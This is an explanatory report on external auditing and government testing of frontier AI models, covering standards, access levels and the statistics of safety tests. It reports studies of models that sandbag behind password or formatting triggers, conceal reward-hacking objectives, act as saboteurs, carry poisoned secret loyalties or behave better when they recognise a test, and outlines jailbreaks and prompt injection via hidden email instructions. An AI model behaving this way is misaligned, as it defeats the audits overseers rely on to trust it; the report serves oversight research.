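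China's technical standard TC260-003, published in February 2024, sets out how to do the assessment, and it became the basis for a national standard that took effect in November 2025. The provider can do the assessment itself or hire a firm to do it. The 2024 standard lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of what the government calls core socialist values, such as incitement to overthrow the state, and most of the rest concern discrimination, unfair business practices and harm to other people's rights.

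The provider must write at least 2,000 test questions and put at least 1,000 of them to the model, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The provider also needs 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. When tested on at least 300 questions from each set, the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of those it should refuse and no more than 5 per cent of those it should answer. The 5 per cent limit prevents a provider from passing with a model that refuses almost everything.

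Those thresholds allow some failures. If the invented company put 300 split requests to its model and the model returned attack code one time in thirty, the company would record about 10 failures. The refusal test allows 15, so the company would pass. This example overstates how well the standard tests for attack code, because the standard's refusal questions concentrate on political and discriminatory content. The provider also writes the questions itself.

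Officials supplement the provider's results with their own tests. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that local offices of the administration were putting batches of questions to companies' models. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the newspaper that its model had failed the first time for reasons that were not very clear. The company asked its peers what to change and passed on the second attempt, but the process took months. The threat of refusal evidently made the company change its model, but officials gave it much less help than a British or Korean company would expect.

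The administration counted 302 services that had completed the filing by the end of 2024. It publishes only the names of services that pass, so the refusal rate is unknown. The count also doesn't measure safety in the sense relevant to this comparison, because a model could answer every political question acceptably and still help someone break into a bank. The interim rules exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the Chinese public, so a developer could run a dangerous model internally without filing it.

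### Voluntary testing in Britain and the United States

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in November 2023, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models for the dangers that frontier developers' safety frameworks address, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Both are government bodies with technical staff, not regulators, and they test unreleased models only if the developers let them. CAISI's 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic covered major new models before and after release.

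Some of that access is deeper than a customer would get. OpenAI said in September 2025 that it had given AISI early versions of its safeguards and versions of its models that did not refuse harmful requests. Testers can find out what such a model can do without spending days getting past refusals.

AISI said in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that it had tested more than 30 models and found universal jailbreaks, techniques that defeat the safeguards for many kinds of harmful request, in every system it tested. But they were becoming harder to find. AISI's experts took about ten minutes to find one for biological misuse in one model, and more than seven hours in another released six months later. This result is closer to a safety outcome than anything the other programmes report, because it measures how well the safeguards resist an attacker. It does not show how much of the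 improvement was due to AISI, since the developers were also working on their safeguards for their own reasons.

Individual fixes are easier to trace to the testers. In 2025 CAISI found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer. An attacker who combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent could have taken control of the computer systems it was using. OpenAI said it fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day. This account comes from OpenAI, which had good reason to present the episode favourably, but it describes specific faults and a completed fix.

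Testers do not need a developer's permission to examine a model if its weights are public. In September 2025, CAISI examined several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on the American models it tested. The US Commerce Secretary, whose department includes CAISI, presented the results as proof of American superiority. A government tester can have an interest in the result even if it does not depend on the developer for money.

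A US executive order of 2026 set up a broader framework under which developers may give the government limited access to a model for a short period before release, so that it can evaluate cybersecurity and national security risks. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) points out that the order does not create a safe harbour (legal protection for companies that take part). A developer therefore gains less legal certainty than it would in a European sandbox or a Korean review.

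BBB National Programs argues that such reviews help the government and companies exchange information, but that accountability also requires standards, transparency and independent evaluation. The organisation runs self-regulation programmes for industry, so it would benefit if more companies joined such schemes. Its distinction is still fair, because a developer can cooperate fully with the testers, learn about a serious fault and release the model anyway.

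Although the testers lack power, other parts of the government have it. On 12 June 2026, days after the order, the US government took export control action over the cybersecurity implications of Anthropic's latest models. Three days later, Politico reported that the government might modify the action, according to BBB National Programs. Developers deciding what to show the testers now have to consider how other officials might use the findings. Some may cooperate more to avoid a surprise, while others may share less.

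### Which programmes reach frontier developers?

Of the bodies described here, only AISI and CAISI regularly test leading Western developers' models for dangerous capabilities. Meta's review in South Korea covered one use of facial recognition, and Google's project in Singapore covered how agents behave. China's filing system applies to developers such as DeepSeek whenever they offer a chatbot to the Chinese public, but it mainly tests what the chatbot will say.

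The difference partly reflects what each programme offers. Protection from fines is valuable to a company that is unsure whether its product is lawful and cannot afford many lawyers, and the EU deliberately favours smaller companies. A frontier developer has lawyers but may lack specialists in biological weapons or access to classified information about attackers, and a government can provide both. The developer can also tell customers that government scientists have tested its model.

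Outside China, all the programmes are voluntary. None of them compared participants with similar companies that stayed out, so it is hard to say how much the participants would have improved without them.

All five programmes also focus on a product, a model or a plan for using data. They do not routinely examine how a company makes decisions, such as whether its managers read the test results before approving a release.

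## How is an external audit of a frontier developer designed?

Brundage and colleagues propose an external audit that would examine a developer's decisions as well as its models. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, say they know of no audit proposal in the literature with a wider scope. Many of the people who proposed the design work for organisations that test AI models and would gain business if audits became common, though they are frank about what an audit can miss.

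The audit would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, theft or tampering, and harm that users suffer through their relationship with a model, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. It would leave out slower social changes, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI. Private auditors would do the work under public oversight, since governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists.

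### From scope to expiry

The audit begins with a contract that specifies which risks the auditor will examine, in which systems, and what she will leave out. She keeps the right to widen this scope later, unlike the officials who carry out a compulsory ICO audit. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to follow up surprises, because a company can pass a narrow audit that leaves out its main risks.

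Next the auditor writes down her criteria, meaning the evidence that would satisfy her. She can take them from laws, international standards, industry practice and the company's own safety framework, and ask specialists to fill the gaps. She should fix her questions, measurements and pass marks before she sees any results, as scientists do when they pre-register an experiment. For the invented company with the leaky filter, she might decide that no more than one split request in 500 may produce working attack code. If she set that limit after seeing the result of one in thirty, the managers could press her for a looser one.

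The auditor then collects documents and logs and interviews staff. If the company refuses access without a good reason, she should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) describes a prototype with a stricter rule. The prototype has four ratings, and the lowest means that the auditor did not get enough access. If she cannot rate one part for lack of access, the whole system gets that rating, so a company cannot improve its grade by hiding its weakest part.

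The auditor also runs her own tests. They have to measure what she says they measure. For example, a quiz about famous computer viruses does not show whether a model can write one. The tests should resemble real use, and she should attack the safeguards as hard as a determined criminal would. She also needs to run enough tests to catch rare failures. If attack code gets through one time in thirty, she would see no failures in ten split requests about 71 per cent of the time, since (29/30)¹⁰ ≈ 0.71. She would need about 90 requests to bring that chance below 5 per cent. The company must promise not to train its models on her questions, and she can plant distinctive text among them so that she can later check whether it did.

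At set points before the auditor finishes, the company can correct factual errors, supply evidence she missed and answer her provisional conclusions. The invented company could point out that she had tested last month's filter, and she would have to check. It could also argue that one in thirty is acceptable, but it could not make her remove the figure. She records the company's objections, and an arbitrator can settle disputes that the two sides cannot. The company can also repair a fault before she publishes.

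The auditor's report states the audit's scope and anything she excluded, how much confidence the audit supports, her conclusions and reservations, her reasoning, and the changes she recommends to fix problems. The board and senior executives receive the full report, and in some cases a regulator does too. The public gets a summary, with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair.

Finally, an audit's conclusion holds only under stated conditions, such as a particular model version and filter setting, and someone must review it when those change. Brundage and colleagues propose matching the frequency of checks to the speed of change. Auditors would examine slow-moving matters such as management and security culture once or twice a year, review each major release or serious incident as it happened, and use automated monitoring for settings that can change overnight. There is no agreement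 yet on how large a change should invalidate a conclusion.

### Why examine the whole company?

Brundage and colleagues describe four ways an auditor can mislead readers about a company even when she is right about everything she examined.

The company may have riskier systems than the one the auditor tested. Suppose she examines the public chatbot and correctly reports that its filter blocks attack code. The company also supplies a version without the filter to a few security firms, and an employee at one of those firms uses it to attack a hospital. Her finding was true of the chatbot, but readers assumed it covered all the company's systems.

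Sometimes the system changes after the audit. For example, an auditor might test a chatbot in March, and the company might loosen its filter in April because customers complained that it blocks harmless questions. The model is the same, so the company can truthfully say that an auditor examined it, but attack code now gets through more often.

Components that are safe on their own can also be unsafe when combined. An AI office assistant might have one component that reads incoming email and another that sends files to colleagues, each of which passes its own test. Once the company connects them, a stranger can get the payroll by sending an email with hidden instructions that the assistant follows.

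Finally, a company may protect its product better than its model. For example, a public chatbot might require customers to log in and have staff watching for suspicious use, so an auditor who tested only the product would report good security. But a copy of the model's weights might be on a research server with a weak password. A thief who copied them could run the model elsewhere without the product's filter, login or monitoring. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have already stolen research secrets from at least two frontier developers.

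Lead auditors would examine computing hardware and management as well as models. Hardware records can reveal activity that the company has not mentioned. If the company's chips could have supplied 100 million hours of work in a quarter and its declared projects used 94 million, any undeclared training run must fit within the remaining 6 million. Information about management helps auditors judge how far to trust the other evidence, since a risk report is less credible if its author's bonus depended on the launch.

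### Four levels of confidence

Few audits could cover all of this in depth, so the four AI Assurance Levels differ in duration, access and cost.

| | AAL-1: limited | AAL-2: moderate | AAL-3: high | AAL-4: very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Several months or more | Several years | Continuous |
| Access | Model outputs and some intermediate reasoning; power to switch filters off; a few internal documents | Gray-box access; safety documents, sample logs, computing records; interviews across teams | White-box access; authority to examine any system or decision | Full access to systems, sites and staff; tamper-evident logs |
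| Methods | Tests for dangerous abilities; limited attacks on safeguards; a few interviews | Repeats of some company tests; extensive attacks; checks that the tested model is the one in use | Constant monitoring; review of major decisions as they happen | Several independent teams; hardware checks; surprise inspections; rewards for whistleblowers |
| Can detect | Abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Negligence; selective reporting of test results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas sampled | Most concealment; large secret training runs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs |
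| Cannot detect | Hidden abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; concealment | Faults outside the sample; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; tampered chips from a supplier | Entirely new methods of evasion |
| Example conclusion | Three weeks of tests produced no evidence of reliable help with new kinds of cyberattack | The company's own test results are reproducible, and it followed its release rules this time | The company has run no secret training above an agreed size | The company has kept to agreed limits on dangerous training, even allowing for attempts to cheat |
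| Estimated cost | $300,000–600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
| Feasible? | Yes; early pilots by January 2026 | Forecast for early to mid-2026 | Perhaps early 2027 | Perhaps late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues call the cost estimates highly uncertain. The dates are forecasts from January 2026, and those for the two higher levels assumed that large investments would begin soon. Some professions would not count the lowest level as an audit, because the auditor relies so heavily on information from the company.

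At both lower levels the auditor assumes the company is not deceiving her. In a limited audit of the invented company, she might find the leak through her own tests. But if the managers told her their staff had found nothing serious, she would largely take their word. In a moderate audit she would read the test log, repeat some of the tests and interview the testers, so she would probably notice if the managers had left the split requests out of their summary. If someone had deleted those tests from the log and the testers kept quiet, she could easily miss them.

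Honest companies can slip through a moderate audit too, because the auditor examines only a sample. Suppose that a company made 40 release decisions in a year and broke its own rules in two of them. An auditor who picks eight at random will miss both about 64 per cent of the time:

(32 × 31) ÷ (40 × 39) ≈ 0.64

If the company picks the eight, she may have no chance at all.

Brundage and colleagues recommend limited assurance as a minimum for all frontier developers and moderate assurance as a near-term goal for the most advanced. If a law required audits at those levels, developers would have to let auditors in, but the auditors would still depend on the developers' honesty, so the audits would not be adversarial.

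An auditor can test a model aggressively without suspecting the company that made it, and the two can still work well together. As evidence, Brundage and colleagues cite penetration testing, in which companies hire testers to break into their computer systems and then work with them to fix the weaknesses.

Deception by the company is harder to rule out because small acts can have large consequences, such as an employee switching off a safety feature or carrying out a model's weights on a memory stick. At the higher levels of assurance, the auditor therefore has to establish that nobody has left out anything important. Even high assurance would not satisfy someone who believed the company would exploit every opportunity to cheat. The standard for very high assurance comes from arms control, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that the United States and China might one day need it to check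 each other's compliance with an AI agreement.

### What developers want from outsiders

The developers that would be audited envision a more limited role for auditors. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes practices among the industry body's member developers. It treats outside assessments as a complement to a developer's internal safety processes rather than a replacement.

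The Forum lists three uses for outsiders. They can confirm the developer's work by repeating its tests, reviewing the test design or checking whether the evidence supports the conclusion. They can examine the model with their own methods, which may reveal problems the developer's methods miss. Or they can act more like consultants than auditors by lending expertise, as when biologists help design a test for knowledge of dangerous viruses.

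Brundage and colleagues also say that audits complement internal safety work, so they and the Forum disagree mainly about control. In the Forum's account, developers engage assessors when it seems useful, and as deeply as seems useful, and give them only the minimum information necessary. The Forum's report does not cover broader auditing or checks on legal compliance. Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to choose her own methods, pursue unexpected problems and, at the higher levels, examine the model's weights. Outsiders could repeat the hypothetical company's 2,000 prompts and correctly confirm its results without learning who approved the release.

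The Forum's members have an interest in keeping that control, but some of their caution is reasonable. Anyone who holds a copy of the weights becomes another target for thieves. Repeating every test is expensive, and a model may answer the same question differently each time. The Forum therefore suggests repeating tests mainly where a result is surprising, important for safety or close to a danger threshold. It also admits that reviews based on paperwork may not show how safeguards perform under attack, since documents describe how they should work.

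### Can auditors work without settled standards?

An auditor compares a company with criteria, and critics can fairly object that frontier AI has no settled criteria. Brundage and colleagues concede that no set is both universally accepted and detailed enough. The Forum said in 2025 that the lack of technical standards made assessors' results difficult to compare. More than a year later, Krywko reported in the Scientific American article *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that there was still no standard for a rigorous audit. Banking has long-established rules for checking the models banks use, but American regulators excluded generative AI from their revised guidance in 2026 as too new and fast-changing.

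Without shared criteria, an audit can penalise the more careful company. Suppose two developers each have a filter that leaks one time in thirty. The developer that promised to keep leaks below one in a hundred fails its audit, while the one that promised only "appropriate safeguards" passes. Other companies would learn from this to make weaker commitments.

Brundage and colleagues say that auditors can start with existing standards, including laws, industry practice and companies' own promises, and add expert criteria where these are weak. They warn against fixing detailed rules too early, because companies may aim to score well on a measure and neglect the danger it was meant to track, and a standard that takes years to revise will soon be out of date. They would rather have an oversight body set broad goals, inspect the auditors' work and let methods change. Their model is the Public Company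 Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of companies listed on American stock exchanges. Governments could also decide how much risk is acceptable and leave private bodies to find efficient ways to stay below that level.

The reply works well for questions of fact but less well for judging whether a model is safe enough, so for now audits can support a report of facts better than a certificate of safety. An auditor needs no agreed safety threshold to establish whether the company ran the tests it described, whether the tested model is the one customers use, or whether managers followed their own release rules. She does need one to declare a model safe enough, but experts may disagree about whether one in thirty is tolerable, and an auditor who picks the limit herself is making policy.

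Two existing standards do not help with the threshold and cover little of the company. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of testing organisations formed in December 2025, has published AEF-1, a voluntary checklist of baseline conditions for an evaluator's independence, access and openness. Bodkin and colleagues note that it does not require access to the development process, the underlying code or the people who build the system. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 covers the management of AI, and Anthropic and OpenAI both hold certificates under it. Its auditors check whether management processes exist, so the invented company could have a certified process for approving releases and still approve the leaky filter.

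### New difficulties in late 2026

By the autumn of 2026 auditors also had more reason to doubt their own tests. Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, gave models the same tasks but varied who was asking. Krywko reports that the effects were small on average, but that the models tended to answer employees of AI companies more cautiously. A model might likewise behave better for an auditor it recognised than for a customer. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says that older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they recognised the person, but that newer ones do not. The study does not show that models set out to deceive auditors.

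There is no agreed remedy. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when it does not appear to expect a test. Steinhardt objects that samples of ordinary use do not help to anticipate new problems. For example, an auditor may need to find out whether a new model can write attack code before any customer asks it to.

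Chiodo also says that auditors need access to people above all, and that a million documents can be as useless as none, which supports Brundage and colleagues' emphasis on interviews. But when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September 2026 that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, Chiodo warned that they would make friends there and find it harder to criticise. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Brundage and colleagues had suggested embedded auditors for monitoring at the higher levels, as American regulators do at large banks and nuclear plants.

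Interviews are also less informative if staff do not understand their own work. Anthropic reported that by August 2026 its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's research and development, meaning that Claude completed most of a task from a general request while a person supervised and approved the result. The person who approved the invented company's filter may not know why it reads only the latest message, because an AI system wrote it.

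Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits. An auditor picks a piece of work, such as a change to how the company trains a model, and asks the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. Between them, they must thoroughly understand its design, how it works and how they produced it. They must also know the main results well, but they do not have to explain what happens inside the model, since nobody in the industry fully can. If they fail, they stop that work, and any release that depends on it, until they can explain it. After repeated failures, the company suspends their unit's permission to release anything and withdraws the affected releases.

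The evidence for the problem is stronger than the evidence for this remedy. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments in which programmers who used AI to learn a new software library understood it less well. Their study of leading open-source AI projects found that people were producing more code while reviewers wrote fewer comments per line, though fewer comments might also mean that the code needed less correction. A team could also explain its filter well without having thought of split requests.

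Audits this thorough would need many more auditors. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialist organisations and government institutes probably had only a few hundred full-time staff working on outside safety assessments of frontier AI. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert to match each role in the development team, because nobody else can audit that role.

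## How much access does an examiner need?

Suppose the company with the leaky filter repairs it and then claims that its model gives no usable help with writing attack code. An auditor has to say whether this is true, and her answer depends on what the company lets her see and change.

If the examiner has only the model's outputs, she sends requests and reads the replies. One piece of working attack code disproves the claim. If she gets none, she can't tell whether the model lacked the ability, refused, or wrote code that the filter then blocked. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) still treats this access as the minimum for an informative audit, because outputs are direct evidence about the system and reveal fewer secrets to the auditor than deeper access would.

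Next, the company switches off the filter and gives her a version of the model that does not refuse. If skilled attempts still produce no working attack code, the claim no longer depends on the safeguards, so a new way around them would not overturn it. If the model does write working attack code, the claim depends entirely on the safeguards, and she has to attack those. Charnock and colleagues add that the model's written-out reasoning can help her tell whether it is refusing or is unable to do the task.

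Training records show what the model could have learned. The fullest disclosure that Charnock and colleagues describe includes the make-up of the training data, the rules for filtering it and a controlled way to search it. If the company says it removed attack code from the data, the auditor can search for any that remains. Finding none would not prove that the model cannot write attack code, because it might learn to do so from ordinary programming lessons. The auditor can also check whether her own test questions were in the data. The company's internal test results may help her decide what to test, since a log entry about split requests would save her a lot of guessing.

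An examiner who has the model's weights can train it on a few examples of attack code and see whether a dormant ability appears. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which training a language model on a few harmful examples almost entirely undid its safety training. In interviews, the examiner can ask staff which tests they dropped and which results worried them.

| What the auditor has | What a clean result supports | What could still be wrong |
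|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | The public system gave no usable help with the requests she tried | Other requests work, or the filter is hiding an ability |
| Outputs with safeguards off | The model showed no such ability when she tried to draw it out | She prompted it badly, or it performed below its ability |
| Training and test records as well | The data she searched had no obvious source of the ability, and the company's tests recorded no failure | The records are incomplete, or the model learned from harmless material |
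| Weights and staff interviews as well | Further training did not reveal the ability, and the staff know of no failure | A better method would reveal it, or the staff are mistaken or lying |

### What a run of clean tests proves

Suppose that every request of a certain kind has the same chance, p, of producing attack code, and that the results are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n requests is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, statisticians commonly set that chance at 5 per cent:

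(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small values of p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 300 trials without a failure, the auditor can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. The true rate may be much lower, but she has not shown that. To show with the same confidence that it is below one in a million, she needs about three million trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the upper limit rises to about 4.7 divided by the number of trials, or 1.6 per cent for 300 trials.

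Someone also has to judge whether each reply would work. At five minutes a reply, three million replies would take 250,000 hours, or about 125 years of full-time work. Auditors can use another AI model as a judge, but it can make mistakes. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) compared its AI judge with human labels on 50 conversations. The judge agreed with the labels on 45 and raised false alarms on the other five. Even if a much better judge raised a false alarm only once in a thousand replies, people would still have 3,000 false alarms to check.

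The trials must also be independent. If the auditor writes 30 requests and rewords each one ten times, she may learn little more than she would from 30 trials, which cannot rule out a failure rate of about 10 per cent.

Even a very large number of trials can mislead an auditor if the tested requests differ from real ones. Suppose a hidden phrase appears in one request in 10,000, and the model writes attack code 70 per cent of the time when it does. A criminal who knows the phrase can include it in every request and succeed 70 per cent of the time. But the failure rate over all requests is only 0.007 per cent, so an auditor testing random requests would need about 43,000 trials for a good chance of seeing one failure.

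The calculation fails completely if the model recognises tests and behaves well during them. Its failure rate under test would then be zero whatever its rate in use, and even three million clean trials wouldn't reveal the difference. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) argues that, for models capable of this, an absence of observed failures is no longer strong evidence of safety. It recommends that auditors train probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal calculations, to predict whether the model is in a test or in real use. If a probe does this consistently better than chance, the model has the information it would need to behave differently in tests. The model may not use that information, so the finding gives the auditor a reason for doubt but doesn't prove deception.

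### Does deeper access change the findings?

Casper and colleagues argued for deeper access in 2024 because queries can reveal failures but cannot guarantee that none exist, and because white-box methods find failures more efficiently. An attacker with white-box access can calculate how each small change to a prompt affects the model's answer, then keep the changes that help. Some of the best attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were first developed this way on open models, whose weights anyone could download, and then worked on these closed models too. Casper and colleagues relied mainly on existing research, and some of their clearest evidence came from image recognition. They did not compare auditors who had different access to the same model.

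Marks and colleagues came closer to such a comparison in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it. The objective was a form of reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores without doing what its developers want. Four teams with different access to the model then investigated it without knowing the objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective.

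Four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from the effect of skill, and people, unlike AI agents, cannot play again once they know the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a paper from Anthropic, describes an agent that played the same game many times. It succeeded in 13 per cent of attempts under realistic conditions, and in 42 per cent when Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings. The agent needed two tools to do well, one for interpreting the model's internal calculations and one for searching its training data. In one run, the agent used the first tool to find signs that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by talking to the model. Anthropic had used this game to develop the agent, so the success rates may be too high.

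Sheshadri and colleagues ran a broader test, and their results give less support to white-box tools. They trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and not to confess to it. An AI agent investigated each model with 13 sets of tools and could make ten guesses at the end. With an ordinary chat alone, it identified the behaviour 35.5 per cent of the time. The best tool raised this to 58 per cent without using the model's internals. With this tool, a second model wrote many fragments of text, which the target model then continued outside the usual chat format.

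White-box tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the models that were easiest to audit. On models trained more strongly against confessing, the agent did slightly worse with the tools than with chat alone. It followed false leads from some of the tools and also neglected useful tools. When it could use the text-continuation tool without the second model's help, it left the tool unused in two-thirds of runs.

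The best tools in the experiment let the agent write the start of the model's reply or leave out the chat format. A public chatbot's ordinary chat window allows neither, so a developer would have to give auditors special access. Still, the experiment is good evidence that an auditor with access to the weights may gain little from them if she lacks the skill to use them.

Lamerton and Roger found a case in which records mattered far more than outputs. They trained three sizes of an open model to encourage violence or sabotage that would benefit a particular politician, but only when the user already held extreme views. With such users, the models did so about 70 per cent of the time. Five standard techniques that relied on outputs never exposed the behaviour, even when the auditor knew what kind of user would trigger it. When the auditor knew which politician to ask about but not what kind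 of user, the best technique succeeded 17 per cent of the time. Each result came from only 30 replies, so a single zero could still occur with a true detection rate of about 10 per cent, but zeros across every model and technique are stronger evidence.

Examining the training data exposed tampering that the outputs had not revealed. An AI reviewer rated a random sample of 100 training conversations, and the planted ones stood out even when they made up only about 3 per cent of the data, though the reviewer raised more false alarms at that level. A real attacker might need to plant a far smaller share. Lamerton and Roger cite research in which about 250 planted documents were enough to install a hidden trigger in models with up to 13 billion parameters. If those documents were among 250 million others, an auditor would have to sample about three million for a 95 per cent chance of seeing even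 one. A targeted search would work better if the auditor knew what to look for.

The study most directly relevant to the claim about attack code is *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). Sandbagging means that a model hides what it can do. The paper describes a contest that Britain's AI Security Institute ran with two partners. One team prepared five models, and a second team had to find out which ones were sandbagging. Two of the models performed badly unless the input contained a secret password. The other three were harmless, though two of those had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, that were meant to arouse suspicion.

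The second team had the weights from the start, but for its first 160 hours of work it could not train the models. It classified only one of the five correctly, and it recommended one of the two sandbaggers as the only model fit for release. It would have done somewhat better had it relied on its probes of the models' internal calculations, but it did not trust them enough. In a further 80 hours, when it could also train the models, it classified two correctly.

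Further training would have helped more if the team had had time to use it fully. One correct worked example from a test was enough to restore a sandbagger's full performance on that test. But harmless models sometimes improved too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been hiding anything.

One of the sandbaggers concealed its skill at hacking exercises by underperforming when the list of available tools had the usual four-space indentation. It did well when the indentation was two spaces. The team suspected this model at first, became less suspicious in the second phase, and never had time to train it on a hacking exercise. Taylor and colleagues later found that such training would probably have exposed it. An auditor with the same access and schedule could have wrongly accepted the invented company's claim.

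Anthropic got a better result when it tested its own pre-release audit on models that were not trying to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work inside the company and mixed them with two harmless ones. An AI agent tested the models in about 2,100 conversations, but its summaries and scores exposed only one saboteur. The summaries had left out much of the evidence, and a researcher who read the most worrying conversations correctly identified all five models within two hours. An outside auditor might find this harder, because the saboteurs misbehaved mostly on tasks like those of Anthropic's own staff, and the auditor would need the company's help to imitate those tasks.

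The most useful kind of access also depends on the question. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) compares the three resources in its title on different auditing tasks. Data and computing power mattered most for measuring unfair differences between groups, while access to internal calculations mattered most for detecting lies and manipulation. In lie detection, more data on average only partly made up for shallow access. Probes trained on some types of lies did much worse on others, and extra access sometimes made this worse, so an auditor with excellent access could still miss lies of a type the probe wasn't trained on.

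In all these experiments, researchers had planted the behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted behaviours may leave clearer traces than natural ones, while Taylor and colleagues think the sandbagging they planted may have been harder to find than sandbagging that arises by accident. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often auditors of a frontier model would succeed.

### What deeper access puts at risk

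Thieves could steal an auditor's copy of the weights, and lesser access can leak secrets too. Charnock and colleagues note that someone who sees the probabilities a model gives to possible next words can work out details of its size and design. A list of weaknesses in the filter would help criminals. A dishonest evaluator with access to a version of the model that does not refuse harmful requests could also use it to plan an attack.

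An evaluator who works for several developers may unintentionally carry trade secrets from one to another. Casper and colleagues reply that employees may pose a greater risk, since developers regularly hire from their competitors. They give no figures for either kind of leak, but the comparison is fair because companies already trust hundreds of people with these secrets under contract.

In many countries, legal privilege lets a company keep confidential advice from its lawyers out of court, but the company may lose that protection if it shows the advice to an outside auditor. Someone who later sues the company could then demand to see the advice. The company could give the auditor the test results and release decisions but hold back its lawyers' comments on them. This works only if the company does not run its safety tests through its lawyers to keep the results secret.

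### How can developers limit the risk?

The simplest protection is to keep sensitive material at the developer's offices. The auditor works on the weights in a secure room or reads documents under supervision. Other industries do this routinely. Casper and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors to visit nuclear sites. Outside evaluators have much less experience working this way with frontier models. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues still considered white-box access beyond the state of the art in outside evaluation. Some developers have since offered to let evaluators work inside their companies.

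Brundage and colleagues suggest that a developer show its most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest that AI tools could summarise material too sensitive to show at all. The Anthropic experiment is a reason for caution about these summaries, because they can leave out what the auditor needs.

A developer can also let the auditor run tests remotely. She sends a test to the developer's servers, which run it on the real model and return the result, so the weights never leave the servers. OpenAI did part of this commercially when it let customers train GPT-3.5 on their own examples without giving them a copy of the model. Casper and colleagues also describe a proposal in which the auditor gets full access to a mock model, builds her tests on it and then submits them to be run on the real one. Some test results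 could still help her reconstruct the weights, so the developer needs a way to object to a particular test. Someone other than the developer should decide the dispute, because otherwise the developer could block any test that might embarrass it.

Cryptography may eventually reduce how much developers and auditors need to trust each other. A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that can run the auditor's test on the developer's model without showing either side the other's secrets. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. Charnock and colleagues say that such tools probably need to become more efficient and easier to use before they work reliably at scale. Enclaves, for example, still require everyone involved to be online at once.

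*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) offers a way for an auditor to check a developer's statistics with fewer model runs. In one version, the two sides publicly choose a sample of cases, the developer runs the model on all of them, and the auditor checks the claimed result by running only some. If g is roughly the size of the error she wants to detect, the full sample grows with 1/g², but the number she runs grows only with 1/g. For an error of one percentage point, that means something like 100 runs instead of 10,000, ignoring constant factors. The method can verify that the developer counted correctly, but not that the sample resembled real attacks.

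Confidentiality terms are the most familiar protection. Financial auditors see a client's secrets under contracts, professional standards and laws that punish misuse. AI evaluators already sign similar agreements, but developers sometimes still disclose very little. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI assured METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. This assurance was of some use, but METR could not verify it without seeing those results.

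Finally, a developer can disclose in stages. Charnock and colleagues suggest that outputs and minimal information might be enough for a minor update, while a large jump in ability might require access to some internals, and a step change might require full access. Temporary accounts that close automatically can limit what an evaluator keeps. However, someone must judge the danger before the evaluation meant to measure it, so a sensible scheme would let auditors ask for more access when a result surprises them.

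Staged disclosure also takes time, and evaluators often have little. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most model evaluations, but outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Besides delaying the release, longer access gives the developer time to change the model, which may leave the evaluator with an outdated version.

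### Does a cooperative examiner need less access?

An examiner working cooperatively with a developer can often find faults with less access. One piece of working attack code is enough for the developer to start a repair, and staff who want her help can tell her about the split requests at the start. The Frontier Model Forum notes that an assessor who wants to repeat a developer's test may need the exact prompts, the scoring rules and a nearly identical version of the model. Willing staff can quickly supply all three and explain any odd results.

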